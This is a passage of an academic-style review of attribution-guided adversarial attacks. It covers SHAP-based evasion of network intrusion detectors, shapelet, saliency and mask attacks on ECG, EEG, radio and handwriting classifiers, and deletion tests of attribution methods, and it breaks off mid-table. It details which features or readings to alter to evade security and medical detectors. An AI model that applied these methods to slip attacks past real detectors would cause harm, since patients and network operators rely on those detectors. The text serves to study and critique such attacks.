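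Altering few features can help an attacker get past a second detector. Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, perturbed mainly the features that Deep SHAP ranked highest. This made the altered records harder to detect with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and flags whatever it reconstructs badly.

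### A random control on packet headers

*When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) includes the random control that the patient-monitoring study lacks. Its inputs are also closer to a time series. The detector, a convolutional network, takes a 10 × 6 table containing six values for each of the first ten packets of a connection. The values are the packet's length, the time since the previous packet, its direction, its TCP flags (markers that manage the connection), its window size (how much data the sender is ready to receive) and its time-to-live, or TTL (how many more routers may forward it).

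Mangiacapre and colleagues computed Deep SHAP values for 100 malicious connections and took the median for each cell. The TTL of the fourth packet ranked first, followed by the window size and direction of the second packet. The attack alters one of the top three cells at a time, raising or lowering its value in whole steps within the permitted range until the detector classifies the connection as benign.

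On 100 new malicious connections, changing the TTL of the fourth packet was enough in 94 cases. Changing the other two cells did not help with the remaining six. An attack that tried up to three random cells per connection succeeded 54% of the time, but it used the original 100 connections, so the two figures don't come from the same data.

The comparison nevertheless understates SHAP's advantage. Altering only the cell that SHAP ranked first succeeded 94% of the time, while the random attack reached 54% with three tries. If those tries were independent, each had about a 23% chance of success, so altering SHAP's top-ranked cell was roughly four times as likely to succeed as altering a random one.

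A simple rule, altering the TTL of almost any early packet, might have worked just as well. The random attack always succeeded when it picked the TTL of any packet from the second to the fifth, though there were very few trials, with at most 300 tries over 60 cells, or an average of five per cell. An attacker could also have found the TTL by comparing benign and malicious traffic, because in the fourth packet most benign connections had a TTL of 128 and no malicious connection did. The detector had apparently learned, at least in part, to tell the computers in the test network apart.

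The other cells also show that SHAP ranks can be misleading about which changes will fool the detector. Direction was the third most important feature overall, but changing it never worked. TCP flags had little importance, yet changing them in the fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth packet fooled the detector in every random-attack attempt.

Mangiacapre and colleagues kept each value within the protocol's permitted range, but they edited the detector's input and sent no altered traffic. A sender can easily set the TTL of its own packets, and raising it rarely affects delivery. But the attack had to raise it well above 128, so the result didn't resemble the benign traffic and an operator could look for such values. The second packet is a bigger problem because in an ordinary TCP connection it is the victim's reply, which the attacker doesn't write. The attacker therefore probably couldn't have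 changed two of the three cells that SHAP ranked highest.

### Sending the altered traffic

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work for altering real packets without checking whether the attacks still did any harm. Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025) made that check in *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*. They set up an attacking machine and a victim server, changed how the attacks behaved, and captured the resulting traffic for the detector to classify.

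Siqueira and colleagues adapted their method from this work. Both methods rank features over missed attacks, then use plots and correlations to pick one. Okada and colleagues had previously used Integrated Gradients, and switching to Kernel SHAP made the attack black-box, but few outsiders can see a detector's scores or feed it records of their choice.

The experiments covered two attacks, guessing passwords and injecting a script into a web page. Each detector was a neural network trained on one of two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 or TON_IoT, and then adjusted to traffic from the test network.

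| Attack | Detector's training data | Feature chosen | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | CIC-IDS2017 | Count of one TCP flag | 95.7% |
| Password guessing | TON_IoT | Bytes sent by the attacker | 100% |
| Script injection | CIC-IDS2017 | Smallest segment sent | 100% |
| Script injection | TON_IoT | Connection duration | 100% |

The attacks still worked after the changes, so the evasion rates are for traffic that someone could really send. But this success was only partly due to SHAP. On TON_IoT, the highest-ranked features included the transport protocol and the state of the connection, which the attacker couldn't readily change. Okada and colleagues skipped these and altered the third-ranked feature in one case and the fifth-ranked in the other. They used their knowledge of networks to decide which features were usable and how to change them. They didn't test random features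 or compare their method with other attacks.

They also did not always alter just one feature in practice. To reduce the number of bytes or the duration, they ended the connection after each attempt, which also changes the number of packets and other summaries. This requires opening many more connections, which a detector that counts connections per minute might flag.

### Features that depend on one another

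*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) gives a formal account of such side effects. Let $z$ be the original traffic, $T$ the change that the attacker makes to it, and $\varphi$ the software that turns traffic into features. The detector then receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that the attacker planned and $\eta$ contains the side effects. In general, the attacker can't calculate $\eta$ in advance, and it may cancel the benefit of $\delta^*$.

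Siqueira and colleagues tried to avoid side effects by choosing a feature that was weakly correlated with others, but they compared only the three shortlisted features. Source load depends on how many bytes the sender transmits and how long that takes. The attack left the sender's bytes, the total bytes, the total load and the duration unchanged, although all four are also in the table.

Attacks can break such rules often. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks on network records and found that up to 80.3% of the altered records were impossible, for example because they combined a protocol with a service that doesn't use it. When they discarded the impossible records, the measured damage fell by between 52% and 99.8% for most attacks. They considered JSMA the most practical of the seven because it alters only a few features,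 while PGD tends to alter them all.

Discarding or repairing invalid records after an attack can make a detector look safer than it is, because the attack was not adapted to the constraints. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, corrected impossible values after each attack, and PGD's success rate fell from 74.6% to 58.8%. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, instead recalculated dependent features at every step of the attack. Without this, 74% to 93% of the altered records broke a rule such as "bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration". Enforcing eight such rules barely weakened the attack. In one test, a convolutional network detected 18.7% of attacks without the rules and 20.7% with them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) similarly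 finds that attacks designed around constraints still succeed, although constraints hinder attacks that ignore them.

Limits on which features the attacker controls may matter more. Zaro let the attacker change 42 of 82 features, excluding those that describe the victim's replies. Each of the 42 could change by up to half a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies or divides a typical feature by about five. An XGBoost detector still caught 99.3% of attacks under a black-box search. An exact solver then showed that, for at least 99.3% of the attacks tested, no combination of changes within the limits would evade detection, so no ranking of features, from SHAP or any other method, could have helped the attacker with those.

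Siqueira and colleagues also attacked an XGBoost model, and a smaller shift in one feature defeated it completely. The choice of features is one likely reason for the different results, though the datasets also differ in many other ways. Zaro removed source ports and addresses because a detector can use them to identify the machines in a test network instead of recognising attacks. Siqueira and colleagues kept both. Zaro suspects, but hasn't tested, that the robust model relies heavily on features the attacker can't change.

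Impossible records can also affect the attributions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME run the model on combinations of features that never occur, such as TCP flags in traffic that doesn't use TCP. A feature might then rank high because of how the model treats impossible inputs. They modified both methods to respect the protocol rules and measured how well the scores matched the effect of replacing the top features. With the modification, the average correlation on neural networks fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for LIME but hardly changed for SHAP (0.63 to 0.62). This gives some reassurance about SHAP, although replacing a feature is a different test from shifting it slightly.

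### From features to sensor readings

An attacker can't tell from a summary statistic's attribution which readings to alter. Suppose a detector uses a patient's average heart rate over an hour, calculated from one reading a minute, and the attacker wants to raise it by two beats per minute. The attacker could add two to all 60 readings or 120 to one of them. If the detector receives only the average, it can't distinguish these changes, but a nurse looking at the series probably could. Mangiacapre and colleagues avoid this problem because each cell in their table belongs to one packet.

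Changing a number in a table also differs from making a sensor report that number. An attacker who intercepts readings on the network, as in the WUSTL test system, can replace one heart rate with another. An attacker who can only interfere with the sensor must create an electrical or optical signal that the device converts into the desired value, and that signal may also affect other measurements.

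An attacker who can rewrite the readings still has to keep them consistent. The WUSTL records contain both a heart rate and a pulse rate, which should normally agree, so altering only one could expose the attack. *ROAST* (2026), a study of attacks on medical anomaly detectors, assumes a more careful attacker, who keeps each vital sign within a plausible range and preserves its relation to the others, for example by choosing a false heart rate that fits the patient's blood pressure. This requires knowing the other readings, so even an attack that alters a single channel may require access to several.

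*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026) simulates attacks on medical waveforms and shows how much consistency between signals matters. When an attack makes an ECG disagree with the pulse signal from an optical sensor, the mismatch is useful evidence of tampering, though a loose electrode can also cause one. When the attacker replays or speeds up both signals together, every detector in the study treats the result as plausible. Catching this kind of attack probably requires evidence from outside the waveforms, such as cryptographic proof of which device sent them.

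## Altering short stretches of a single waveform

In a series with one channel, such as a single-lead ECG, the attacker can choose only which time steps to alter. Researchers have chosen them using patterns in the training data, queries to the model, gradients, and masks that the attack learns as it runs. Most of these methods use no explanations, so they are useful baselines for attacks guided by attribution.

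### How SFAttack finds and alters a shapelet

A shapelet is a short stretch of a series whose shape is typical of one class. For example, a dip just after the main spike might appear in most abnormal heartbeats and few normal ones. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SFAttack, an attack based on shapelets.

The attack first looks for the stretch that best separates each class from the others. To test a candidate $s$, it slides $s$ along every training series and records the closest match. It then splits the training set $D$ into the series that match within some threshold ($D_1$) and those that don't ($D_2$), and computes the information gain

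$$\mathrm{gain}(s) = H - \frac{n_1 H_1 + n_2 H_2}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

Here $H$, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies of $D$, $D_1$ and $D_2$, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of series in the two groups. Entropy is zero when a group contains only one class and highest when the classes are evenly mixed. With two classes, a shape that appears in every series of one class and in none of the other gets the highest possible score.

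The attack then computes the gradient of the loss and divides it into the part inside the shapelet, $g_s$, and the rest, $g_r$. It scales both parts to the same length and combines them:

$$p = \frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2} + 0.1\,\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|_2}.$$

The small second term lets the attack change the series outside the shapelet too. Gu and colleagues add it because the classifier might otherwise recognise the class from the rest of the series.

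Next, a discrete cosine transform rewrites the perturbation $p$ as a sum of waves. The attack deletes the slowest quarter of them, leaving those that complete a cycle in about eight time steps or fewer, then converts the result back and rescales it to the original length of $p$. The idea is that people easily notice a shift in level but overlook a fast ripple. The filter also spreads some of the change beyond the shapelet, because confining a change to a short stretch takes slow waves as well as fast ones.

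The attack repeats the gradient and filter steps ten times. It pushes the series towards one particular wrong class, that of the most similar series with a different label, since similar classes should be easiest to confuse. (The formula in the paper would pick the least similar series, which is presumably a slip.)

Gu and colleagues tested the attack with white-box access on heartbeats (ECG), hand gestures (UWave) and speech sounds (Phoneme). The classifiers were TCN and InceptionTime, which are convolutional networks, and MiniRocket, which feeds the results of fixed convolutions into a linear classifier. The table gives the range across the three classifiers. L2 distortion is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the last column uses the lowest value among the six other attacks tested on each classifier.

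| Dataset | SFAttack success | PGD success | SFAttack L2 | Lowest L2 of other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | 82.6–84.6% | 80.4–84.6% | 10.3–14.2 | 13.3–16.5 |
| UWave | 74.9–75.6% | 70.3–76.2% | 13.6–15.3 | 17.6–18.9 |
| Phoneme | 89.5–91.7% | 85.0–91.5% | 4.6–4.8 | 5.1–5.8 |

Gu and colleagues report a reduction in L2 distortion of about 17.4%. Compared with the least distorting competing attack in each test, the reduction ranged from 6% to 23%. Success rates were similar to those of the best competing attacks.

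### Shapelets are features of the data

A shapelet is easy to interpret, but it isn't an attribution, which depends on the model and usually on the individual input too. SFAttack finds shapelets from labelled training series without using the classifier, so it would choose the same stretch whichever of the three classifiers it attacked.

This helps an attacker who has similar data but no access to the model, because the attacker doesn't need to transfer a ranking from a surrogate. But the model may not use the shapelet. A network might recognise abnormal heartbeats by a slight offset from one hospital's equipment, much as the intrusion detector in the last section had learned to tell the test computers apart. Altering the shapelet might then have no effect, while gradient saliency would point to the time steps where the offset mattered.

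Gu and colleagues offer a proof that attacking the shapelet raises the loss more than attacking the rest of the series. But the proof starts from an inequality about the classifier's outputs, which it justifies only by the definition of a shapelet, and that definition doesn't mention the classifier. Another of their theorems points to a different choice. If a small change must stay inside a segment $s$ and have a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, it can raise the loss by about

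$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla L(s)\|_2,$$

where $\nabla L(s)$ is the part of the gradient inside the segment. The best segment of a given length is therefore the one with the largest gradient, whether or not it is a shapelet. SFAttack already computes this gradient at every iteration, so testing that rule would have taken little extra work, but the paper doesn't include it.

In one test, on the ECG data with InceptionTime, the paper compares shapelets with random segments of the same length. Attacks on shapelets had a success rate of 82.6% and an L2 distortion of 13.25, compared with 81.9% and 15.28 for random segments. Using shapelets made the changes about 13% smaller but barely raised the success rate. The two conditions were less different than they sound, because each segment was half as long as the series, and a randomly placed half would overlap at least half of the shapelet on average.

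*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) compares two attributions. It attacks networks that recognise a character from the path of the pen. Each edit deletes the point with the highest Grad-CAM score and inserts a new one halfway between two neighbouring points where the scores are lowest, so the number of points stays the same. The attack repeats this until the network makes an error or the number of edits reaches a limit.

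On handwritten digits, these edits reduced the network's accuracy from 98.9% to 25.5%. Choosing the positions by gradient saliency instead reduced it only to 64.6%. Because the edits delete points, this fits the earlier distinction between scores suited to choosing which inputs to erase and scores suited to choosing which to change slightly.

However, the edits chosen with Grad-CAM distorted the characters more. Their similarity to the originals was 0.746, compared with 0.849 for those chosen with saliency, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM tended to pick neighbouring points, so repeated deletions could cut a corner off a stroke, whereas saliency spread the edits more evenly. The larger distortion may account for some of the additional errors. Tamura and colleagues didn't test edits at random positions.

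No one seems to have compared segments chosen by attribution, segments chosen as shapelets and random segments under the same budget. Existing tests each cover part of that comparison, but they use different data and kinds of change, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

### Searching for positions with queries

An attacker without gradients can look for sensitive time steps by experiment. BlackTreeS, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, introduced in 2023, nudges a whole region of the series by a small amount $\eta$ and scores it by how much the loss changes:

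$$s_{t_1:t_2} = \left|\frac{L(x + \eta\, e_{t_1:t_2}) - L(x)}{\eta}\right|.$$

Here $e_{t_1:t_2}$ is 1 from time step $t_1$ to $t_2$ and 0 elsewhere. The search starts with a few large regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones (up to 20), splits each into four and scores the pieces. It repeats this until every region is a single time step. The attack then estimates the gradient at each chosen position separately and alters the readings there. If the model still isn't fooled, the attack searches again, up to 100 positions.

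BlackTreeS's region score approximates the sum of the gradients in the region, so the method in effect estimates gradient saliency through queries, although it doesn't use an explanation. It can overlook a region where raising some readings increases the loss and raising others reduces it, because the two effects cancel.

Ding and colleagues also ran the attack with random positions, keeping the number of positions and the gradient estimation method the same. The detector was an autoencoder, and the figures are averages over five classifiers.

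| Dataset | Searched positions: success | Searched positions: detected | Random positions: success | Random positions: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWave | 57.5% | 14.3% | 27.5% | 49.8% |
| Climate | 70.3% | 21.0% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Eye | 93.8% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 53.5% |

This is strong evidence that position matters, although the search made extra queries that the random version could have used to try several draws. The UWave and Eye series have several channels, and each test set has only 80 or 88 series. The comparison with PGD is less informative because PGD's settings were probably poor. It succeeded only 41.6% of the time on UWave even though it had exact gradients and could alter every reading.

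Searching takes many queries, and attacks on forecasts have to repeat the search for each new input window. An earlier method, nVITA, uses differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidates from a population of possible changes and keeps those that damage the forecast most. Each candidate specifies a time step, a channel and an amount. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering a single reading this way took about 3.5 seconds per window on electricity data and up to 16 seconds on data from an oil investment fund.

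Xiao and colleagues speed up this process by learning from earlier attacks. They run nVITA on 100 windows, record which reading it alters in each and by how much, and train a small convolutional network to predict both for new windows. The trained network produces an attack in under a second without querying the forecaster again. It uses no explanation, but it can only learn positions that the original search could find.

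The learned attack was often weaker than nVITA. On the electricity data, with the largest changes tested, nVITA raised one forecaster's relative error from 0.54 to 0.88, while the learned attack raised it to 0.62. A relative error of 1 is the error from always predicting the average. Across the three forecasters tested on this dataset, the learned attack caused between 23% and 44% of the increase that nVITA did. Making the learned changes 1.75 times as large closed much of the gap, but also gave the attack a larger perturbation budget.

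The network also did poorly at matching nVITA's positions, picking the same time step at most 20% of the time on exchange rates and the oil fund. Yet when the changes to the exchange rates were small, it sometimes did more damage than nVITA. Either nVITA had missed the best positions or the position mattered little. Xiao and colleagues didn't compare their network with choosing positions at random or always altering the last time step, so it is unclear how much the network had learned about individual windows.

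*INTARG* attacks a live stream only at moments the attacker chooses. On two datasets, it caused up to 2.17 and 2.42 times as much forecasting error as an earlier method that altered a similar share of time steps.

### Saliency on radio signals and masks on brain recordings

Radio receivers can use neural networks to identify how a signal encodes its data. *An Electromagnetic Signal Adversarial Examples Generation Method Based on Saliency Map* (Zhou, Zhang and Li, 2023) attacks such networks with BP-JSMA, a faster version of JSMA. BP-JSMA ranks all points by their saliency for the target class and alters the top 5% together, rather than searching for the best pair of points. If that isn't enough, it alters the next batch. It also limits the change at each point to a third of the signal's peak.

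The table gives the ranges over four networks and two public datasets. All three attacks aimed for a particular wrong class.

| Attack | Success | Points changed | Largest change | Time per signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP-JSMA | 97.3–98.3% | 9–15% | 0.38–0.50 | 17–43 s |
| JSMA | 96.4–97.1% | 4–9% | 1.8–2.6 | 201–487 s |
| PGD | 65.9–69.2% | 56–70% | 0.8–1.4 | 1.2–1.6 s |

PGD's low success rate is weak evidence about saliency. PGD made larger changes to more points than BP-JSMA did, so its budget allowed perturbations like the ones BP-JSMA found, and a well-tuned PGD should have done at least as well. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test randomly chosen points, so it's unclear how much the saliency ranking contributed to BP-JSMA's high success rate.

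An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, so the attacker chooses which electrodes to alter as well as which time steps. In *SAGA*, Feng, Wang and Ding let the attack learn both choices. Each electrode and each time step has a weight, and the attack can change a reading only if the weights of its electrode and time step are both above zero. At every iteration, the attack adjusts the weights along the gradient, keeps only the largest, and then updates the perturbation.

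When limited to 5% of electrodes and 5% of time steps, or about 0.25% of the readings, SAGA still reduced accuracy by an average of 77 percentage points across three datasets and two networks. An attack similar to PGD, with the same maximum change but uniformly sampled electrodes and time steps, reduced accuracy by about 20 points. SAGA learned which positions to alter, which probably explains much of this gap, although the two attacks also optimised their perturbations differently. The test sets seem to have been small, since every accuracy under attack on one dataset is a multiple of one-ninth.

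SAGA mostly chose electrodes close to each other and short, unbroken periods. This would suit an attacker who can briefly interfere with one part of the scalp. Feng and colleagues suggest that a change at one time step affects how the network processes later ones, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the whole recording.

In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked epilepsy models that convert an EEG into maps of how strong each brain rhythm is across the scalp, instead of using the waveform directly. A five-second recording from 22 electrodes has 110 combinations of electrode and one-second slice. The attack uses differential evolution to select up to five of these combinations and changes the strength of the rhythms there.

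This sparse attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the best attack on the whole map. But when a change exceeded the size limit, the sparse attack spread the excess over all the electrodes. Without this step, it succeeded only 30% of the time, so much of its success depended on changing all the electrodes. The whole-map attack also lost part of its perturbation when converting the maps back into voltages, which made it a weaker baseline.

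The altered recordings fooled models that read the raw EEG only about 1% of the time, so a hospital that ran both kinds of model could treat disagreement between them as a warning. Yu and colleagues also describe a modified attack that fools both kinds, with success rates of 11% to 64% on the raw-EEG models. For either attack, the attacker needs a copy of the model and a complete recording to alter before the model processes it.

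### Total distortion and peak height

Concentrating a change on a few time steps can reduce the total distortion but make the largest change bigger. Suppose a classifier's score is linear over 100 time steps, with a slope of 9 at ten of them and 1 at the other 90. An attacker can lower the score by 9 by changing each of the ten steep steps by 0.1, for a total change of 1, or by changing all 100 steps by 0.05, for a total change of 5.

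| How the attacker lowers the score | Steps changed | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal changes everywhere | 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Equal changes at the ten sensitive steps | 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Equal changes at ten other steps | 10 | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Changes in proportion to the slopes | 100 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Changing only the sensitive steps requires less total change than changing every step equally, but the peak change is twice as large. Changing the wrong ten steps makes both the total and the peak much larger. Changing every step in proportion to its slope gives the smallest total.

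The last row helps to explain the SFAttack results. An attack that can alter the whole series can also alter only part of it, so confining the change to part of the series can never reduce the smallest distortion that works. If SFAttack needed less distortion than the other attacks, those attacks hadn't found the smallest perturbations that would have worked. Shapelets may have helped by keeping a short optimisation from changing unimportant time steps, but a better optimiser might achieve the same result without them.

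Feng and colleagues measured the trade-off between altering fewer readings and changing each one more. They looked for the smallest peak, meaning the largest change to any reading, that reduced one network's accuracy to zero. When the attack altered 10% of electrodes at 10% of time steps, the peak was 1.1% of the recording's highest value. It rose to 4.8% when both fractions were 5%, and to 42% when both were 2%. If every altered reading changed by about the peak amount, the Euclidean length of the whole change was roughly eight times as large at 2% as at 10%. Making an attack too sparse can therefore increase both its peak and its Euclidean length.

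Among the radio attacks, BP-JSMA made the opposite trade-off, altering nearly twice as many points as JSMA on average but keeping its largest changes about 80% smaller.

Ding and colleagues calculate that an attacker who alters only one-fiftieth of the positions can make each change 50 times as large for the same total Euclidean length. This overstates the gain, because Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The correct factor is $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven.

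### Visibility to a norm, a filter and a person

A norm measures the size of a change but not its shape. Raising one reading by 1 has the same Euclidean length as raising 100 readings by 0.1, but on a plot the first may be an obvious spike and the second a faint ripple or a slight shift in level. The handwriting attack is an extreme case because deleting one point and inserting another shifts every point between them by one place. Comparing the two series step by step can then show a large difference even if the drawn character looks almost the same.

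Other measures miss some changes too. Gu and colleagues also report dynamic time warping, which stretches two series to line up their shapes before comparing them, so it largely ignores shifts in timing. Zhou and colleagues use structural similarity, a measure from image research that combines brightness, contrast and structure. They treat brightness and contrast as unchanged, which leaves little more than a correlation between the two signals. Adding a constant to the whole signal would be visible when comparing the plots but wouldn't affect that correlation.

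Localised changes are harder for some detectors to catch, but not for all. The autoencoder caught 14.3% of BlackTreeS attacks on UWave, compared with 91.8% for a black-box attack on the whole series. *INTARG* also found that its selective attacks were harder to detect than the earlier method's. But the detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* did slightly better against sparse attacks than against full ones.

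A filter can also remove a change without detecting it. SFAttack keeps only fast ripples, and averaging each reading with its neighbours over eight time steps would remove most of them. The same filter would leave a long shift in level almost unchanged. Replacing each reading with the median of its neighbours would remove many isolated spikes. The step meant to hide SFAttack's changes from people may therefore make them easier to filter out, though Gu and colleagues didn't test any filters.

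Whether people overlook fast ripples is also uncertain. Tamura and colleagues object to ordinary attacks on handwriting because fast jitter makes the strokes look unnatural. Both views could be right, since a ripple may blend into a noisy speech recording but stand out on a smooth pen stroke. None of these studies had people look for the changes, though Tamura and colleagues propose this as future work. Such a test should use the display that staff normally see, because a ripple that is obvious in a plot of 100 time steps might be invisible on a screen that shows 10,000.

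## Whether attribution methods agree on which parts of a heart recording matter

Errors in an attribution map carry over to the time steps an attacker picks from it. If two methods highlight different parts of the same heartbeat, the attacker must decide which to trust, as must a developer who uses the maps to look for weaknesses. In *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Utrecht compared 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms. They ran no attacks, but one of their experiments closely resembles one.

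### Four experiments on single heartbeats

Arends and colleagues had 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. From each ten-second recording they took the median beat, one noise-reduced heartbeat that the ECG software computes from all the beats, in eight leads (channels). They trained 90 convolutional networks, ten to recognise each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, with each of the ten starting from different random weights. They used nearly all the recordings for training and tested the networks on 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random recording with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

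For each ECG, the researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of attribution maps across all time steps and leads. Some closely related methods agreed. GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP values with gradients, had a correlation of 0.96 with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input. But gradient saliency did not correlate with "gradient × input", which multiplies each gradient by the corresponding reading. Grad-CAM and related methods mostly had correlations below 0.10 even with each other, and all correlations between different families of methods were low.

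Low agreement doesn't show that the maps are wrong. In the earlier fault example, SHAP and saliency ranked different time steps first, and both rankings were correct for what each method measures. In a heart recording, multiplying by the reading shifts the scores towards the QRS complex, the tall spike that appears when the main chambers contract. Agreement on individual time steps is probably lower than these correlations, because Arends and colleagues smoothed the maps over windows of 31 readings, or about 62 milliseconds, before comparing them.

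They then tested each method's self-consistency by comparing its maps across networks that differed only in their starting weights. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. It was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient saliency over noisy copies of the input, and 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a modified gradient.

This matters to an attacker who takes the map from a surrogate. The Utrecht networks' maps differed a good deal even though the networks shared their architecture and training data, which an outsider could rarely arrange. Maps may differ even more if the surrogate is a different type of model from the target. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), the average rank correlation between attributions from tree-based and linear models was only 0.287 on data with more than 50 features. The maps needn't be wrong,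 since two equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a heartbeat, but the surrogate's map is a poor guide to the target either way.

**Dependence on weights.** If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Arends and colleagues randomized the weights of one atrial fibrillation network layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Correlations with the original maps fell for every method, and most ended near zero. Maps from saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) still somewhat resembled the originals when all the weights were random. Some of the pattern in those maps must therefore come from the recording or the architecture. This could also explain part of SmoothGrad's high self-consistency, because anything that doesn't depend on the weights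 will be the same for all ten networks.

Finally, they tested how well each method finds influential inputs by altering the highest-scoring 1% of readings, running the network again, and repeating this until they had altered 30%. They replaced each reading with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus random noise. AUROC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad, and to about 0.65 with saliency, gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP, another approximation of SHAP. It fell to about 0.75 with most other methods, but was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

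SmoothGrad was the best guide to damaging changes, even though its maps depend partly on something other than training. The way the researchers altered the readings may have helped it. At 500 readings a second, neighbouring values are nearly equal, so interpolation hardly changes an isolated reading and most of the damage must come from the noise. The experiment therefore partly tests sensitivity to noise, which gradients should predict well.

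Arends and colleagues don't report what happens when the altered readings are random, so it isn't clear that Grad-CAM did better than chance. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* does include this control. Removing the highest-scoring 20% of a recording lowered the classifier's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random map. But the QRS complex received 61.4% of the total importance, and it contains the tallest spike in an ECG, which is easy to find without an attribution method. An attacker who altered only that spike might have done about as well.

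Suh and colleagues, by contrast, ranked Grad-CAM first of 11 methods by a large margin. Two of their three measures assess whether the map highlights the right part of the recording. Their networks detected premature beats in recordings of several beats, and a blurry map can single out one of those beats. Each input to the Utrecht networks was a single beat, so a useful map had to distinguish parts of that beat. Grad-CAM may be precise enough for choosing which heartbeat to alter but too coarse for choosing where to alter it.

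### Deletion as an attack without a size limit

The experiment with altered readings is a version of the deletion test, the usual way to check an attribution when nobody knows the right answer. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring time steps and watches the output fall. If the mask $M$ marks those steps and $r$ holds the replacement values, the model receives

$$x' = x + M \odot (r - x),$$

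so the perturbation is $\delta = M \odot (r - x)$. This is an attribution-guided attack with a limit on the number of altered steps and none on the size of each change. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) writes deletion to zero in the same way, as $-M \odot x$, and relates its effect to the model's gradient. For small readings, the output falls by roughly the sum of each deleted reading times its gradient. Gradient × input estimates exactly this.

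We can therefore learn something about the quality of attacks from results on the quality of explainers. A deletion test replaces values using a fixed rule, whereas an attacker can search for the most damaging values. The damage from deletion is thus a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do by changing the same time steps with no size limit. We can infer much less about attacks with a small $\epsilon$, since erasing a tall spike is a large change.

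Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, replaced deletion with an actual attack. They score a set of inputs $S$ by the smallest perturbation within $S$ that changes the prediction:

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \text{ and } \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S.$$

If an attribution has found the right inputs, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction should be small when only the top $K$ inputs can be changed, and large when only the others can. This size is estimated with masked PGD, and the test is repeated for different values of $K$. PGD can miss the smallest perturbation, so the estimate may be too high. The experiments used images and text, but the definition also allows time series.

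Hsieh and colleagues object to deletion because it favours inputs that are far from the replacement value. If the replacement is black, bright pixels look important and a dark dog may not. Replacing ECG readings with zero would likewise favour the QRS complex, whose readings are far from zero.

A series with many replaced values may also look unlike anything in the training data. The model might then fail because the input is strange rather than because it has lost useful information. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two remedies. ROAR retrains the model on the damaged inputs, while ROAD fills the gaps with more plausible values. Arends and colleagues used a modified version of ROAD.

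An attacker succeeds whenever the model's output is wrong, whatever the cause. Retraining the model makes the test less relevant, because the attacker faces the original model. Schlegel and Keim compare replacing readings with values outside the normal range to an adversarial attack. But if a model fails on almost any strange input, as theirs may have done, the attacker could have chosen the time steps at random. An operator can also detect strange values more easily.

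### Classes and replacement values

The same attribution method can pass a deletion test for one class and fail it for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, tested five methods on four public datasets. They deleted up to half of each series in two orders, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring steps. Their degradation score is the average gap between the two:

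$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(P^{\text{low}}_i - P^{\text{high}}_i\right),$$

where $P_i$ is the model's probability for the class in question after $i$ of the $m$ deletions. A positive score means that deleting the high-scoring steps did more harm. A score of zero means that the order made no difference.

The paper also reports an adjusted score, which is the overall average minus half the gap between the two classes' averages. Because 300 series were sampled from each class, the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class averages, and the higher one can be calculated from the overall and adjusted scores. The table shows results for Occlusion on InceptionTime networks. The noise has the same mean and spread as the series.

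| Dataset | Replacement | Both classes | Worse class | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordA | Noise | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
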